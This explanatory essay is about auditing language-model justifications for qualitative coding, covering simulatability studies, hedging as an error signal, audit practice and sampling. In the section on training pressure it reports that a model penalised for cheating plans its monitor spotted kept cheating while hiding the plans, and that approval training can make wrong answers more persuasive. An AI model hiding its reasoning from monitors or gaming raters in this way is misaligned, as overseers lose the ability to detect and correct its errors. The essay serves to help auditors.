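Testing a justification by editing the passage takes many runs of the model, so a hospital with thousands of coded remarks could do it for only a few. Even if nobody knows how faithful the other justifications are, they might help a reader predict how the model will code similar remarks, or identify which codes are most likely to be wrong. Researchers can test both uses without knowing what happened inside the model.

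### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on related inputs. These predictions can be checked against the model's actual decisions, whereas expert ratings of justifications, as in Jeldtoft and Yousef's study, are opinions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures simulatability for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or which group of pedestrians a car should hit. Each trial had four steps.

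1. The model read a description, gave an answer and explained it.
2. An observer, which was another model, saw the description and the answer but not the explanation. It predicted how the first model would answer a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details.
3. The observer received the explanation and predicted again.
4. The first model answered the similar case, which showed whether each prediction was right.

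The study used 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers. Most of the similar cases came from real datasets, so the changes were realistic.

An observer who already predicts well has little room to improve. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.18 to 81.44 percent. The gain is (0.8144 − 0.7118) / (1 − 0.7118), or about 0.356, which means the explanations reduced the observers' errors by about 36 percent. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy.

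All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Some of the improvement came from fewer false predictions that the model would change its answer. When the model kept its old answer, observers wrongly expected a new one in 17 to 39 percent of cases without an explanation and in 12 to 20 percent with one. The two strongest observers made this mistake least often without an explanation, and their accuracy rose by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

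The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8 percent for diabetes but only 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. On short written scenes about social stereotypes, which resemble interviews more than a list of symptoms does, the gain was 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. A hospital that codes interviews should probably expect a gain closer to these two figures than to the 36 percent.

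Some explanations misled observers. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

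### An explanation from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, for instance by pointing out which symptoms usually matter in heart disease. The researchers tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
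|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low pay, junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five observers predicted a model's answer about this second employee correctly from its own explanation, but incorrectly from the other model's.

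This comparison bears on whether a model has privileged access to itself, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the ability to draw on internal information that outsiders cannot reliably recover from the model's behaviour. The substitute model had seen the same description and given the same answer. If its explanations had worked as well, nothing would have suggested that the originals contained more than good general reasoning. The originals did slightly better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes as evidence of self-knowledge.

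The advantage is real but small, and it doesn't require a model to observe its own decision. A model that associates short service with leaving may mention short service in its explanation simply because it makes the same association again. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets similar findings this way. It attributes models' advantage over other models in predicting their own behavior to each model's access to its own learned concepts, and does not treat the findings as evidence that a model is aware of its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the related possibility that a model trained to have certain preferences reports them correctly by recalling a stored fact about itself.

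Other experiments give conflicting results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did after training on the same data. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence for a different kind of self-knowledge, in which a model's account of its behaviour tracks changes that its training examples do not reflect.

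The table gives the hospital a reason to get the justification from the model that chose the code. It also gives a reason for caution, because a model that had no part in the choice could write one nearly as useful for prediction.

### Reasoning, highlighted sentences and afterthoughts

Feature attribution is an alternative to explaining a model's answer in the model's own words. Software changes parts of the input and measures how much each part affects the output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the two methods. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. The observer, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

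Hong and Roth put the attribution results into words to make the comparison fair, using phrasing such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers the observer predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Change across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
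| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Attribution results reworded by a model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential single word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

A stiff template that quoted the sentence helped much more than a fluent rewording of the attribution results. If the model wrote the justification in the nurse's record after the code, that justification belongs in the third row. Naming the sentence that most affected the code might help a reader more, but finding that sentence requires the kind of edits that the hospital wanted to avoid.

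The large gain from step-by-step reasoning needs some caution, because the reasoning can practically give the answer away. In one example, the observer had to predict the answer to a question about when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning mentioned that the passage said nothing about such an office. Reasoning from Llama 3 8B raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so most of what the observer learned was about the passage rather than the particular model.

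*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations helped observers more than their reasoning traces did. The traces were about five times as long, and observers may have struggled to find the important parts. It would therefore be premature for the hospital to replace justifications with traces based on the June results.

### When explanations mislead people

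The observers described so far were models, and people may benefit less from explanations. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which could be due to chance, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

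The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Other explanations led them to abandon a correct first guess. One volunteer read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than certain other jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, but it did not. An auditor who feels more confident after reading an explanation should therefore not assume they understand the model better.

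Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit when models explained mistakes and other unexpected behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. Training the models on the results of experiments made their explanations more specific. The more specific explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because the details were often wrong. In another example, a model had to choose two television shows from a list and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, the model cited the show's popularity. But when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

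These results probably differ from the earlier ones because the tasks differ. A model deciding about heart disease mostly uses the symptoms a sensible reader would expect, so a sensible explanation predicts its answers. An explanation is likely to be least helpful when the model has done something odd, which is when an auditor most needs one.

### Wording as a symptom

An auditor can also use a justification without believing it. Ahtisham and colleagues tested whether a justification's wording shows that a code is wrong. They had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label teachers' remarks from 63 transcripts of mathematics lessons. They judged the models against the labels that trained educators had already given the same remarks, with very high agreement.

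They then trained a simple program on 80 percent of the 30,300 explanations to predict whether a label was correct, using only which words its explanation contained. On the remaining labels, the program was right 81.1 percent of the time, with an F1 score of 0.83. Its published scores imply that always giving the more common verdict would have been right about 54 percent of the time. The result may somewhat overstate how well the program would do on new remarks, because the four models labelled the same remarks and the researchers divided the labels at random. The training set could have included one model's explanation for a remark, and the test set another model's explanation for the same remark.

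Explanations for wrong labels contained more hedges, such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "realize". They were also longer for most codes. Words such as "because" and "therefore" were more common in explanations for correct labels. Contrasting words such as "but" and "however" did not predict whether a label was correct.

Some of the useful words varied by code. For "restating", which requires a teacher to repeat a pupil's words exactly, "verbatim" was a good sign and "rephrase" a bad one. An explanation that mentions rephrasing in effect describes a different code. A human reader could notice this too, but the program can check thousands of explanations.

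Codes that needed more interpretation were harder to check. Even programs trained separately for each code scored only 0.48 for "pressing for reasoning" and 0.46 for getting pupils to respond to one another's ideas, compared with 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy". Codes such as "reporting seems futile" are more like the difficult ones.

Ahtisham and colleagues look for signs in the wording of a rationale, much as a doctor can learn from slurred speech without relying on what the patient says. The word "might" can be a reason to recheck a code even if the rest of the justification has nothing to do with how the model chose that code.

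Signs of error in a rationale, such as hedging, are useful only while they continue to accompany errors. Ahtisham and colleagues found errors by Claude harder to detect than those by GPT-5 or o3, and expect the signal to weaken as models write better. Training could weaken it faster if a developer rewarded a model for justifications that pass a check for these signs, because the model could learn to leave out the hedges while making as many mistakes as before. A prompt that asks for confident language might have the same effect.

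Hedges also mean different things in different models and tasks. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, studied seven models on multiple-choice tests and found that answers were right 96.1 percent of the time when the visible reasoning contained no hedging words. About a quarter of all answers had no hedging words in their reasoning, but the share was more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than 1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared how 13 models used hedging phrases on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted one another, and found that the same phrase could accompany different levels of confidence on different tasks. The hospital would have to work out how much confidence "perhaps" indicates for its own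 model and codebook.

### Using the nurse's record

To test whether hedges in a model's justifications predict coding errors, a researcher could check 200 codes by hand. Suppose 50 of the justifications contain hedges and 20 of those codes are wrong, while only 15 of the other 150 are wrong. A researcher who started with the hedged justifications would find 20 of the 35 errors after checking a quarter of the codes. The researcher should still check a random sample of the rest, because they contain the other 15 errors.

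The nurse's record would be near the back of this queue. Its justification is short, has no hedges and includes "because", but the rival code "discouraged by the manager" fits the passage equally well. The "because" deserves little weight, since causal words were rare even in explanations of correct labels, at about 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong ones. The "high" confidence rating doesn't add much either. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations helped prediction more when models reported high confidence, but high-confidence answers were correct only 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for medium-confidence answers.

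The researcher can also use the justification to predict how the model will code a statement from another nurse, who says, "I gave up on near-miss reports. I never heard back, though my manager always thanked me." The researcher would expect "reporting seems futile", because this nurse got no response either. But in the invented tests with edited passages, that code became much less likely without the sigh. This statement has no sigh, so the prediction could easily be wrong.

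The justifications might still be useful across the whole study. Suppose a colleague predicts the codes for 40 new passages and gets 28 right without the justifications and 32 with them. The normalized gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 33 percent, which would be a good reason to keep reading the justifications.

Predicting the codes correctly would not prove that the missing response produced the code for this nurse. If managers who sigh usually also never reply, a colleague who looks for silence will predict most codes correctly even though the model is reacting to sighs. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for nurses who describe just one of these behaviors. The forty interviews may include few such nurses, and a high average could hide the model's mistakes on them.

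## Who audits, with what access and under what incentives

Checking codes by hand and rerunning a model on edited passages both take time, and both require someone who knows enough to do the work and is free to report a bad result. Qualitative researchers learned how hard this is to arrange when they began carrying out the audits Guba had proposed.

### Early audits

Two early accounts came from evaluators, who study how well a programme works and need conclusions they can defend. In *Qualitative Evaluation Audits in Practice*, Greene, Doughty and three colleagues at Cornell University (1988) described audits they had experienced themselves. They reached an "interim consensus" that an audit could improve an evaluation, make it easier to defend and encourage people to use it, but they left several controversies about auditing for further debate.

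A year later, Whitmore and Ray (1989) drew on two audits in *Qualitative Evaluation Audits* and called the method an excellent tool for quality control. Ray had also been one of the five Cornell researchers, and both articles were written by people who took part in the audits they described, so their approval is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be.

Whitmore and Ray stressed the need to negotiate the contract thoroughly and to introduce the auditor properly to the evaluation and its records. If the contract doesn't specify what happens when the auditor finds a serious fault, the researcher can treat the finding as a suggestion.

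How well an audit detects bias depends on whether the bias left a trace in the files. If a researcher interviewing hospital nurses asked follow-up questions only when the nurses mentioned their managers, the auditor can see this in the transcripts. But if the researcher found most of the nurses through a friend who had quarrelled with management, the auditor will learn of it only if someone wrote down how each nurse came to take part. Similarly, a model's log includes any slanted remark in the prompt, but not a bias the model acquired in training.

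Neither article settled what standard an auditor should apply. Akkerman, Admiraal and colleagues proposed three criteria in *Auditing quality of research in social sciences*, their redesign of Halpern's procedure. The links between data and conclusions should be visible to the auditor. They should also be comprehensible, meaning that the researcher has given reasons for them, and those reasons should be acceptable by the logic and existing knowledge of the field. The nurse's record does fairly well on the first two criteria, since it includes a quotation and a reason. Only someone who understands hospitals and interviews can judge whether it meets the third.

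### Who the auditor was

The word "audited" in a published study can mean many things. In *Reflections and review on the audit procedure* (2018), De Kleijn and Van Leeuwen drew on their own audits and a review of studies that had used the redesigned procedure. They recommend that researchers report their relationship to the auditor and the audit's purpose, and make the records available for review.

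*Challenges Experienced and Observed during the Implementation of Leprosy Strategies*, a health study from southern Ethiopia, reports that an "external auditor" examined the research, and identifies this auditor in brackets as the supervisor. A supervisor knows the subject and may read the files more carefully than a stranger would. But supervisors often approve a study's design at the start, and an audit that found problems would reflect badly on them too. Because the study discloses who the auditor was, readers can discount the audit accordingly.

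De Kleijn also co-wrote *The generic skills learning systematic* (2022), which sorted what university students said they had learned from a course on complex problems. The team published its auditor's report, *Audit summary*, so readers can see what one audit involved.

The audit was formative, meant to improve the study while the researcher could still change it. The auditor commented on every document in the trail and met with the researcher to discuss the changes. The audit report covers the introduction and the methods, which both passed on every criterion. It contains no separate verdict on the findings, although Guba had defined half of the auditor's job as tracing findings to the data.

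The auditor and researcher also agreed that the report's existence could confirm that the study was visible and comprehensible. This is partly reasonable, because an auditor who cannot follow a trail should stop before writing a report. But it means that any study with a finished report passes two of the three criteria. Some of the remaining indicators concern how well the researcher responded to the auditor's comments, so the auditor was partly grading work the auditor had helped to shape. An audit like this is more valuable as help with the research than as an outside verdict on it.

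The most useful part of the report describes the auditor's failed attempt to repeat the coding, first with a simplified version of the rules, which proved harder to use, and then with the original. The auditor's codes often matched the researcher's but also often differed. Neither of them could treat the differences as evidence against the coding scheme, because the auditor had little training in it and had worked quickly. The exercise took a long time and added little to the audit, although discussing the differences improved the definitions. An auditor who quickly recodes twenty passages coded by a model and disagrees on six likewise can't treat those disagreements as evidence against the coding scheme.

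The researcher found the audit insightful but long and sometimes daunting, and had not known how much they would need to explain to an outsider. The study's records were separate files until the audit turned them into a trail that someone else could use.

Auditors may also lack the necessary skills. According to *Addressing researcher fraud*, most academics have no experience of an audit that considers fraud, and if asked to do one, they will probably write something closer to a peer review. A peer reviewer mostly asks whether a study makes sense as described, while an auditor has to ask for the document behind the description. When a model did the coding, the auditor also needs to know how to rerun it and how to edit passages so that they still sound natural. A ward sister and a programmer might do this better together than either would alone, since the ward sister knows what a manager's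 sigh usually means and the programmer would notice that the software had reordered the fields.

### Records written for the auditor

People who expect an audit prepare for it. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), Shore and Wright describe how British schools, universities and charities had to produce paper trails and minutes to make themselves "supposedly auditable". They found that what auditors measured distracted them both from teaching, research and the care of students.

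The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often causing unintended harm. Much of the change in an organisation happens before the auditor arrives, when it builds the systems and reports that an auditor will want to see.

Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tried to explain why auditing persists despite so many complaints. He thinks that people who repeatedly produce audit records come to treat them as the facts of performance, even if they know how much the records leave out. He doesn't consider this wholly bad. For example, health economists had an idea of what a patient's care cost, but hospitals could not act on it until accountants began to record those costs.

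The same could happen with a structured rationale. A required field for the best rival code would make human analysts look for one, and they would then record the manager's sigh. After a few hundred passages, though, some analysts would probably enter whatever came to mind.

Power's argument is useful as a warning, but it can't be used to estimate how often researchers write their journals with an auditor in mind. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits critics' complaints that the original thesis relied too much on Britain, tended to select cases where the effect had already occurred, and lacked a mechanism.

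Research on accountants is more direct. Staff on a financial audit write working papers, which record the evidence and their conclusions, and more senior colleagues review them. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005) studied this process in the public sector and found that seniors and managers believed reviewers differed greatly in what they cared about. They adjusted the presentation and content of their papers to suit the reviewer, but were less aware that their own juniors did the same when writing for them.

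Reviewers can sometimes tell when a memo is slanted. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?*, gave auditors a memo about whether a client's main customer would pay its debt. Some memos set out the evidence neutrally, while others stressed whatever favoured the writer's conclusion and played down the rest. Reviewers relied less on the conclusions of the slanted memos. However, Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, found that reviewers' expectations about how preparers would style a workpaper could make them either better or worse at finding errors.

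Tan and Yip-Ow's experiment offers limited reassurance to readers of a model's rationales. Their memos played down the contrary evidence, but the nurse's record omits the sigh altogether, so its reader has no slant to react to.

### Ratings that shape rationales

Training can have a similar effect on a model without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer has a model write several justifications for each code and pays people to choose the best. Training then makes the model more likely to produce justifications like the chosen ones. If the raters check every quotation against the transcript, the model should learn to quote more accurately.

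But the raters cannot see what produced the code. If the sigh produced it, they may still prefer a neater justification about the missing response to one that correctly credits the sigh. Over many such comparisons, the model's justifications would become more convincing and might become less accurate about what produced its codes, but the raters would not see any loss of accuracy.

Direct evidence shows that training can have this effect on reasoning traces. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training whenever a monitoring system found plans to cheat in its trace. With enough of this pressure, the model stopped writing the plans down but kept cheating. Other researchers have found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them. These experiments did not involve interviews, so they show that the problem can occur but not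 how common it is in qualitative coding.

The effect of training on explanations depends on what is rewarded. Cheah et al. and Zhou et al. rewarded explanations that matched the results of reruns, and accuracy improved on the kinds of influence they trained for. An auditor should therefore ask what the raters could check. If experts had the transcripts when they gave feedback, their involvement is a reason to trust the model's quotations, but not its account of how it chose the code.

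### A second model as auditor

A model can review thousands of coding decisions for little money, which would remove much of the cost of an audit. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects. Members were discussing whether new projects had succeeded in their probation period. GPT-4o decided whether each of six codes applied to each of 3,149 messages and gave a brief rationale for every decision. One code covered remarks about how well a project's mentors were doing their job.

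The prompts had first done well on a test set of 120 emails, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00. One of the researchers then checked by hand 60 of the passages the model had marked as positive for each code. Between 8 and 53 percent were wrong, depending on the code. The model had sometimes ignored the codebook's exclusions, for instance by counting a bare mention of a mentor. It had also coded some writers as applying a criterion when they were debating whether it should matter.

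The researchers then used GPT-4o again to critique the four least accurate codes. They gave it the passage, the definition, the first rationale and a description of the two kinds of mistake. They told it to reject a code only if none of the reasons in the rationale held up.

| Code | Wrong among the 60 checked | Mistakes the critic caught | Critic's rejections that were right | F1 before and after |
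|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 84% | 79% | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Technical and market value | 47% | 75% | 91% | 0.52 → 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 75% | 80% | 0.83 → 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 58% | 100% | 0.83 → 0.87 |

For mentor engagement, the percentages imply that the critic caught about 27 of 32 mistakes and wrongly rejected about 7 good codes. This is a large improvement for a code that had been nearly useless. The figures may slightly overstate the critic's performance, because the researchers tested it partly on the passages from which they had learned which mistakes to warn it about.

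The critic reviewed only positive codes, which made up 15 percent of the answers. This kept the cost down, but it could not find passages the first run had wrongly left uncoded. Dunivin and colleagues suggest also checking a sample of the uncoded passages, and running a critic on them if mistakes are common.

The coder and the critic were also the same model with the same settings, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a model misreads 200 of 2,000 passages. A reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes and misses a fifth of the errors would leave 40. If the reviewer instead shares the model's misreading in 100 of the 200 cases, it will miss all of those and a fifth of the rest, leaving 120. The reviewer and coder would agree on those 120, and their agreement could look like confirmation.

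The policy code may be an example. The critic missed about 5 of the 12 mistakes on that code. Dunivin and colleagues connect this with the difficulty of distinguishing a debate about a rule from a use of it, which had also caused many of the original errors. They did not try a critic from another developer, so it is unclear how many of the misses came from using the same model twice. A different model would be a better critic, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share some misreadings.

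The first rationale may also bias the critic toward agreeing with it. The researchers had this worry even about the human who checked the 60 passages, so they required that person to judge each passage only by its content and the definition. Running a critic with and without the rationale would show how much the rationale changes its judgments.

The human check also revealed that the researchers' codebook had never made clear whether debating a criterion should count. They tightened the rule and corrected some of their earlier labels. The critic could not have found this problem because a critic applies the rules it receives. A person still has to decide when the rules are at fault.

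Even a very good critic of this kind would judge only whether the passage supports the code, not what produced the code in the first run.

### An audit of 2,000 passages

Suppose the hospital study has 2,000 coded passages, each with a structured rationale. If it takes ten minutes to compare a rationale with its transcript and the codebook, checking them all would take more than 330 hours. The auditor can check a random sample instead, after deciding what failure rate would be serious. In this example, that rate is 5 percent, or 100 rationales that the data do not support.

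If 5 percent lack support, the chance of drawing a sound one is 0.95, and the chance that a sample of *n* contains only sound ones is about

0.95ⁿ

With a sample of 59, the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unsupported rationale. Checking the sample would take ten hours.

If all 59 are sound, the auditor can report with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of the rationales lack support. Dozens of unsupported rationales could still remain among the 2,000. To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, the auditor would need a sample of about 300. If the auditor finds one failure in 59, the best estimate is 1.7 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to about 9 percent.

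The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every unsupported rationale. An auditor who notices only 80 percent of them will detect a failure in about 4 percent of passages, and the chance of finding at least one in 59 passages falls to 91 percent. Raising it back to 95 percent would take 74 passages. The auditor can measure their own detection rate by having a colleague hide 20 wrong codes with fluent justifications among the real ones, then counting how many they catch.

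Errors may also be concentrated in one code, as they were in the Apache emails. If the model used "reporting seems futile" for 120 of the 2,000 passages and 48 of these lack support, the errors affect 40 percent of that code's passages but only 2.4 percent of the study's. A sample of 59 from the whole study then has about a 24 percent chance of missing them all, while a sample of ten from that code alone has a chance of only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The auditor should therefore draw some passages from every code that matters to the conclusions.

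The auditor has to draw the sample, but only after the researchers hand over the full list of runs and a fixed copy of the files. Researchers who know which 59 passages the auditor will read can tidy those and leave the rest. They could also leave embarrassing runs off the list. The auditor can roughly check for this against the provider's bill, which shows how much text the team sent to the model.

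So far the auditor has only read. With access to the same model version, the auditor can also run each of the 59 passages ten more times (590 runs) to find codes that change from run to run. Counterfactual edits take more effort, so the auditor might choose 12 of the 59 at random and test four versions of each: the original, one without the quoted words, one without the strongest detail that the rationale left out, and one with an irrelevant phrase in place of the quoted words. At 100 runs per version, software can do all 4,800 runs unattended, and most of the auditor's time will go into writing passages that a nurse might have said.

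If the quoted words make no measurable difference in 3 of the 12 passages, the best estimate is that a quarter of the study's rationales cite words that the code did not depend on. The true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. Even if the quoted words made a measurable difference in all 12 passages, the true share could still be as high as about 22 percent. The auditor would have to edit all 59 passages to make the same 5 percent statement about stated reasons as about support, which would take 23,600 runs and a lot of writing.

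An honest report would give the two results separately, because saying only that the rationales "passed an audit" would hide the difference between them. The auditor could write that all 59 rationales had support in the transcripts, and that in 3 of the 12 passages tested with edits, removing the quoted words did not change how often the model chose the code. The auditor may also want to test difficult passages like the nurse's, where a misleading reason seems more likely, but should report those results separately because the passages are not a random sample.

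### What each level of access allows

An auditor can certify only what their access lets them test.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can certify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved outputs, with transcripts, codebook and logs | Trace quotations, judge support, and follow changes to the prompt and codes | That the records explain how the process changed, and that unsupported rationales are probably rarer than a stated rate | Whether the stated reasons affected the codes |
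| Ability to rerun the same model version | Repeat runs, edit passages, and shuffle the codebook | How stable the codes are, and whether particular words affected them in the passages tested | Passages nobody tested, and how the model combined several influences |
| Model internals | Record and alter the model's computations, and keep an unchanged copy | That a particular internal change alters the code in the cases tested | A complete account of the choice that a person could read |

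Saved outputs are enough for Guba's audit, provided the files are genuine. Rerunning the model can also help the auditor check that. If a file contains the code "discouraged by the manager" but the model never returns it in 100 runs with the same prompt and settings, the auditor has reason to ask whether someone edited the file or the log lists the wrong model version.

Access to internals means having the numbers that make up the model and those it computes as it reads. An auditor might find a pattern of activity that appears when a text mentions a manager, suppress it, and see whether the nurse's code changes. This can reveal an influence that would be hard to remove by editing the words. But the auditor may misjudge what the pattern represents, and a hospital is unlikely to have the specialists this work needs.

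With a closed model, the people who have this access usually work for the company that sells it and have an interest in a good result. An outsider has less reason to be lenient but often gets only the saved outputs and a way to send new requests. A company could let an outside auditor examine the internals under contract. Whitmore and Ray's advice to negotiate first would then matter a great deal, because the company may want to choose the tests or approve the report before anyone else sees it.

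A model with downloadable weights avoids this conflict, since the researchers can give the auditor the same copy they used. If the hospital prefers a closed model, the researchers should find out when the provider plans to withdraw the version they used and schedule the reruns for before then.
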